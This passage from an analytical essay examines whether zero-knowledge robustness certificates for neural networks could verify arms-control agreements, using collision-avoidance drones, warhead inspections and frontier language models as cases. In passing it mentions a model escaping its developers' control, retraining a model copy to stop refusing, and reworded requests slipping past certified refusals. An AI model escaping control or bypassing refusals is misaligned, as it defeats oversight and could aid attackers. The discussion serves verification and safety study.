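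Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would not produce certificates for hidden networks, however. They expect that the powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy for formal verification. AI would write ordinary programs together with proofs about them, and hardware built to a global standard would run only programs that come with proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs are one of several things this hardware could check before it acts. They hope that networks of these devices could also restrain military and economic competition by exposing each participant to the effects of its actions on others. But rivals would first have to install hardware that they all trust, and agreeing on that is much harder than agreeing to exchange files.

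The software half of the plan has advanced. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI systems that write code together with a proof of correctness succeed on 82% of test problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but thinks that giving up generally capable AI for it would be uncompetitive. This is a bigger worry for rival states than for companies, because no regulator has authority over both states.

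*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, comes closest to describing an exchange of certificates. It argues that if two parties can write down a property they both care about, one can prove to the other in zero knowledge that the property holds. The essay's examples are that a DNA sequence has not been flagged as dangerous and that a computing cluster stayed below an agreed amount of computation during training. Assurances based on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, are much harder to trust unless the owner also shares a lot of sensitive data.

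### Objections from Dickson and from Cullen and colleagues

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so the proof did not address the other 80%. Likewise, a certificate for a drone's network does not cover the drone's sensors, motors or orders.

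Defenders reply that a model of the world can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. CROWN's bounds work this way. Dickson also accuses the approach's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe responds that a safety specification can itself contain probabilities.

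Katz and colleagues proved several non-trivial safety properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2017. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify such properties. That objection is wrong for small control networks but much more plausible for systems that talk to people.

Dickson's other objection, which matters more to a rival state, is that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. He concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, with access to hardware, source code and designs, and he doubts that leading AI companies would agree to that. He sees no way to match a proof to a chatbot on the internet.

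Dickson's objection no longer holds for chatbots, because a user can now obtain a proof of inference showing that a committed language model produced the answer on the screen. It still holds for a weapon whose outputs the rival never sees. The defenders' essay proposes cryptographic authentication by special hardware, but concedes that the parties must be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A rival would therefore have to trust chips that the owner guards and may have manufactured.

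Cullen and colleagues raise the separate problem that a certificate does not show that a prediction is right or that the input is genuine. If an attacker has already altered an image enough to push it well inside the region of a wrong class, the network can be certifiably robust around the altered image. A random audit avoids this if the parties agree on the correct class of each input beforehand, but in the field nobody has the correct class to compare with.

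They also warn that certificates help attackers, who learn where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A rival state is among the least trusted readers, so this advice contradicts the idea of exchanging certificates with one.

How much an attacker gains depends on the kind of certificate. FairProof reports a radius for every input, which shows where the network is weakest. PANDA reports only whether each input passes at a radius that both sides already know. In an audit, the failures reveal the most. If a network passes on 1,993 of 2,000 inputs, the other seven are good places to start an attack.

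A small change to PANDA could hide which inputs failed. For each input, the prover would commit to a secret number b and prove two things about it:

$$b(b-1) = 0, \qquad b\,(u - U) \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the limit in the claim and $U$ is the bound that CROWN computed. The first condition forces b to be 0 or 1. The second allows b to be 1 only if the certifier accepted. The prover would then show that the 2,000 secret numbers add up to at least 1,993. The rival would learn that the network passed the audit, but not where it is weak.

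Cullen and colleagues question whether partial protection is better than none, because users may then neglect other defences and certificates could end up as "security theater". Between states, the corresponding danger is that a government could cite many valid certificates to show that its weapons are safe, when every one of them concerns changes too small to see.

### Does a rival want the other side's weapons to be robust?

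An accepted certificate often does not reassure a rival state. If a network that recognizes the rival's tanks in drone footage is robust, small changes to the tanks' appearance will not fool it, so the rival would be better off if the network were fragile. The rival could learn from a certificate only that one cheap countermeasure is unlikely to work, which is useful intelligence. The owner might publish such a certificate as a deterrent, but the rival has no reason to demand one in a treaty.

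Rival states' interests overlap where a mistake would harm both. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported American missile launches after detecting sunlight on high clouds. The United States had as much interest as the Soviet Union in preventing such false alarms.

Suppose an air-defence network computes a threat score from an aircraft's altitude, speed and climb rate. A rival state wants the score to stay below the level at which the battery fires for every altitude from 9,000 to 12,000 metres, every speed from 220 to 260 metres per second and every climb or descent rate up to 5 metres per second. Local robustness is the wrong claim here, because a network that mistakes an airliner for a bomber, and does the same for all nearby inputs, is locally robust at that input. PANDA's form of claim can express the rival's limit with a single row of $C$, once it allows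 a separate radius for each coordinate.

If the owner publishes the flight conditions under which the battery never fires, bomber pilots could avoid being fired on by flying at an airliner's height and speed. The owner can prevent this by letting an officer or a second sensor override the network, but then the battery can fire on an aircraft that meets the published conditions, and the certificate no longer protects the airliner. A missile-warning network has the same weakness. If it is certified never to raise a false alarm for some sensor pattern, the rival knows which pattern to imitate to disguise a real launch.

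Certificates therefore suit guarantees that are hard to exploit. Collision avoidance is among the better candidates. A pilot who knows that a drone will always turn away could chase it out of an area, but that would harm the owner far less than a gap in its air defences.

### A collision-avoidance network on a patrol drone

In a hypothetical case, two states patrol the same strait, and one flies drones with collision-avoidance networks like those of ACAS Xu. That state declares the networks, registers commitments to their weights, and lets the other state's inspectors examine the drones between flights. The two states agree on a list of claims, for example that "strong right" always has the best score when another aircraft is near and approaches from the left.

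This property matters to the rival because its crew could die in a collision that neither government wants. The input box also has physical dimensions, in feet, degrees and feet per second, and its radius can reasonably be based on the known errors of the drone's sensors.

Good advice at one moment does not guarantee a safe flight. To prove that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, the owner would need a world model containing the equations of motion and an assumption about what the other pilot does. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts, and a minimum distance is easier to agree on than the correct advice in every situation. The certificate could become one step in that larger proof, but no proof about the network can stop an operator from switching the system off.

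To find out whether the drone uses the committed network, inspectors can have a small computer that both sides trust compare the drone's stored weights with the registered commitment.

If both sides trust a computer to read the weights, they may not need the zero-knowledge proof, because that computer could run a certifier directly and display the result. With α,β-CROWN, it could also prove many true claims that PANDA cannot.

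The proof still has two advantages. First, a program that computes a commitment can be short, while a leading certifier is a large program in which either side could suspect a trap. Second, the owner can prove new claims without another visit. If a drone and a fighter nearly collide, the rival can ask for a claim about that exact situation and have the certificate the next day, provided the weights have not changed since the last inspection.

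#### If the owner cannot produce a certificate

A missing certificate can be weak evidence that a claim is false. Of the 186 claims about the ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 competition for certifiers, CROWN and α-CROWN alone proved 54. An owner limited to these two methods would have no certificate for the other 132, yet 85 of those (64%) are true. If a treaty treated every missing certificate as a violation, most of its accusations against this owner would be wrong. The share would change because a treaty would cover different claims, but a missing certificate still wouldn't prove a violation.

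Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof of any kind or length, there must be some way to violate it, since every computer has a finite number of states. When CROWN fails, this shows only that its bounds were too loose, and a longer proof may well exist.

The owner can sometimes improve its chances of a proof by splitting the box into smaller ones and proving each separately. A zero-knowledge version of branch-and-bound would help more, but nobody has built one. If the claim is false, the owner should not reveal a counterexample to settle the matter, because that would give the rival a working attack.

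A better solution is a licensing rule that lets a drone fly in the strait only if its owner has produced certificates for every claim on the list. A missing certificate would then keep the drone on the ground, without anyone being accused, until the owner found a proof or trained a network that is easier to certify. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise put the burden of demonstrating safety on the developer once a system is risky enough. An owner could probably meet that burden for networks this small.

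### Warhead inspections, where the object is in the room

Arms control already has a well-known proposal for using zero-knowledge proofs. A state that has promised to dismantle nuclear warheads must convince an inspector that the objects it presents are real warheads without revealing their secret design. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains its solution with marbles.

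Alice has two small bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, both buckets hold the same large random number of marbles. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell how many Alice added because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair for last.

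In the real procedure, neutron detectors replace the buckets. The inspector compares the warhead with a reference warhead, called the template, by sending neutrons through both. Before the measurement, the host sets the two groups of detectors to identical random values. Each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0, so one that starts at 5 and registers 4 more ends at 1. The random starting values make the final values look random too, but subtracting one group from the other reveals any difference between the objects. In computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a test object.

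The host could still try to cheat by preparing the detectors to suit a fake. In the version Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented, the inspector therefore chooses at random which detectors go with which object. One round gives 50% confidence, and five rounds give 95%.

The neutrons pass through the object itself, so the result cannot refer to another warhead. A robustness certificate refers only to committed numbers, which an inspector must separately connect to a machine. Both methods still require someone to establish first that the reference is genuine, meaning that the template is a real warhead or that the committed network is the one the drones carry.

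Glaser and colleagues also distinguish inspections that compare an object with a template from those that check a few agreed attributes. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system of the second kind. It confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. The weakness of attribute checks is that the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating they will miss. A robustness certificate is an attribute check with the same weakness, because the owner knows that nothing outside the boxes is checked. Checking that the stored weights match the commitment is the equivalent of a template comparison.

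Nuclear inspectors may also have simpler equipment than drone inspectors. Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid information barriers because each side finds it hard to be sure that such a device has no hidden functions. Their detectors never record the secret in readable form. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) presents a scheme that protects a warhead's design without relying on electronics or software for encryption. A drone's network weights exist only as stored data, so an inspector needs an electronic device to read them, and the inspection needs an information barrier.

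The largest difference between networks and warheads is that a network's weights can be copied. Plutonium is scarce, so a state that dismantles a real warhead has one fewer, but a state that deletes a network in front of inspectors may have a thousand copies elsewhere. Nuclear treaties limit the number of weapons. Limiting the number of copies of a file would achieve very little, so a treaty about networks would have to limit what particular machines do.

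### A frontier language model

A rival worries instead that a leading language model might help its owner break into power grids, help terrorists design a pathogen, or escape its developers' control. None of these dangers can be expressed as a box of inputs and a list of inequalities.

Supporters and critics of formal guarantees largely agree that harmlessness is hard to specify formally for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a precise rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against giving advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain,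 and prefers uses such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson adds that someone who wanted to prove that an answer misinforms nobody would not know whose minds to model.

Even a perfect certifier would not help a rival state much. Suppose it proved that, for every input in a small box around a request for a nerve-agent recipe, the model's answer starts with a refusal. The proof would not cover a reworded request that lies outside the box, and the model could still give the recipe after the refusal.

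Both states have an interest in refusals that are hard to bypass, because neither wants the other's public chatbot to help terrorists. But the owner's own hackers and weapons designers would not use the public version. They could train a copy of the model to stop refusing, and the certificate would still be true of the committed weights.

The rival can check which model is running only where it sees the model's outputs. It could buy access to the public service and request proofs of inference. It can't do this for the uses that worry it most, because they take place inside government and company data centres and it doesn't see the outputs.

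A rival state can learn nothing from a missing robustness certificate for a frontier model, because no developer, however careful, can produce one. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has about five million times as many parameters as the largest transformers in the certifiers' competition. The licensing rule that works for drones would therefore ban every frontier model, which a government could do without cryptography.

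Some people reject the idea of waiting for a proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because any such proof depends on assumptions about the real world that may be wrong.

Zero-knowledge proofs that do not depend on a certifier look more useful for these models. An owner could prove that a committed model got a certain score on an agreed test, as South and colleagues proposed, or that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. A rival state can understand these claims and may care about them. However, a proof about computation at one data centre does not cover computation at an undeclared one.

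### What a treaty would have to ask for

Research on verifying international AI agreements has concentrated on this large-scale end. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined how states could confidentially oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

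None of these approaches centres on robustness certificates, which is reasonable for systems of that size. The drone's networks, however, are so small that a state could train them on ordinary computers that no chip monitor would cover. Certificates and device inspections could help with small military networks that oversight of large data centres would miss.

A certificate can help verify compliance with an obligation only if the obligation can be written as limits on a network's outputs over a stated set of inputs. No arms-control treaty in force contains such an obligation. Much of the diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons instead concerns a rule that humans must keep control over the use of force. A proof about a network's outputs cannot show that an officer looked at them before the weapon fired, so evidence of human control would have to come from command procedures, the design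 of the controls and records of who approved what.

States could start with narrower promises. Two navies whose drones share a strait could add a list of certified claims and the right to inspect a few drones each year to an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. These terms would cover one network on one type of aircraft, and each side could tell what it was getting from the other.
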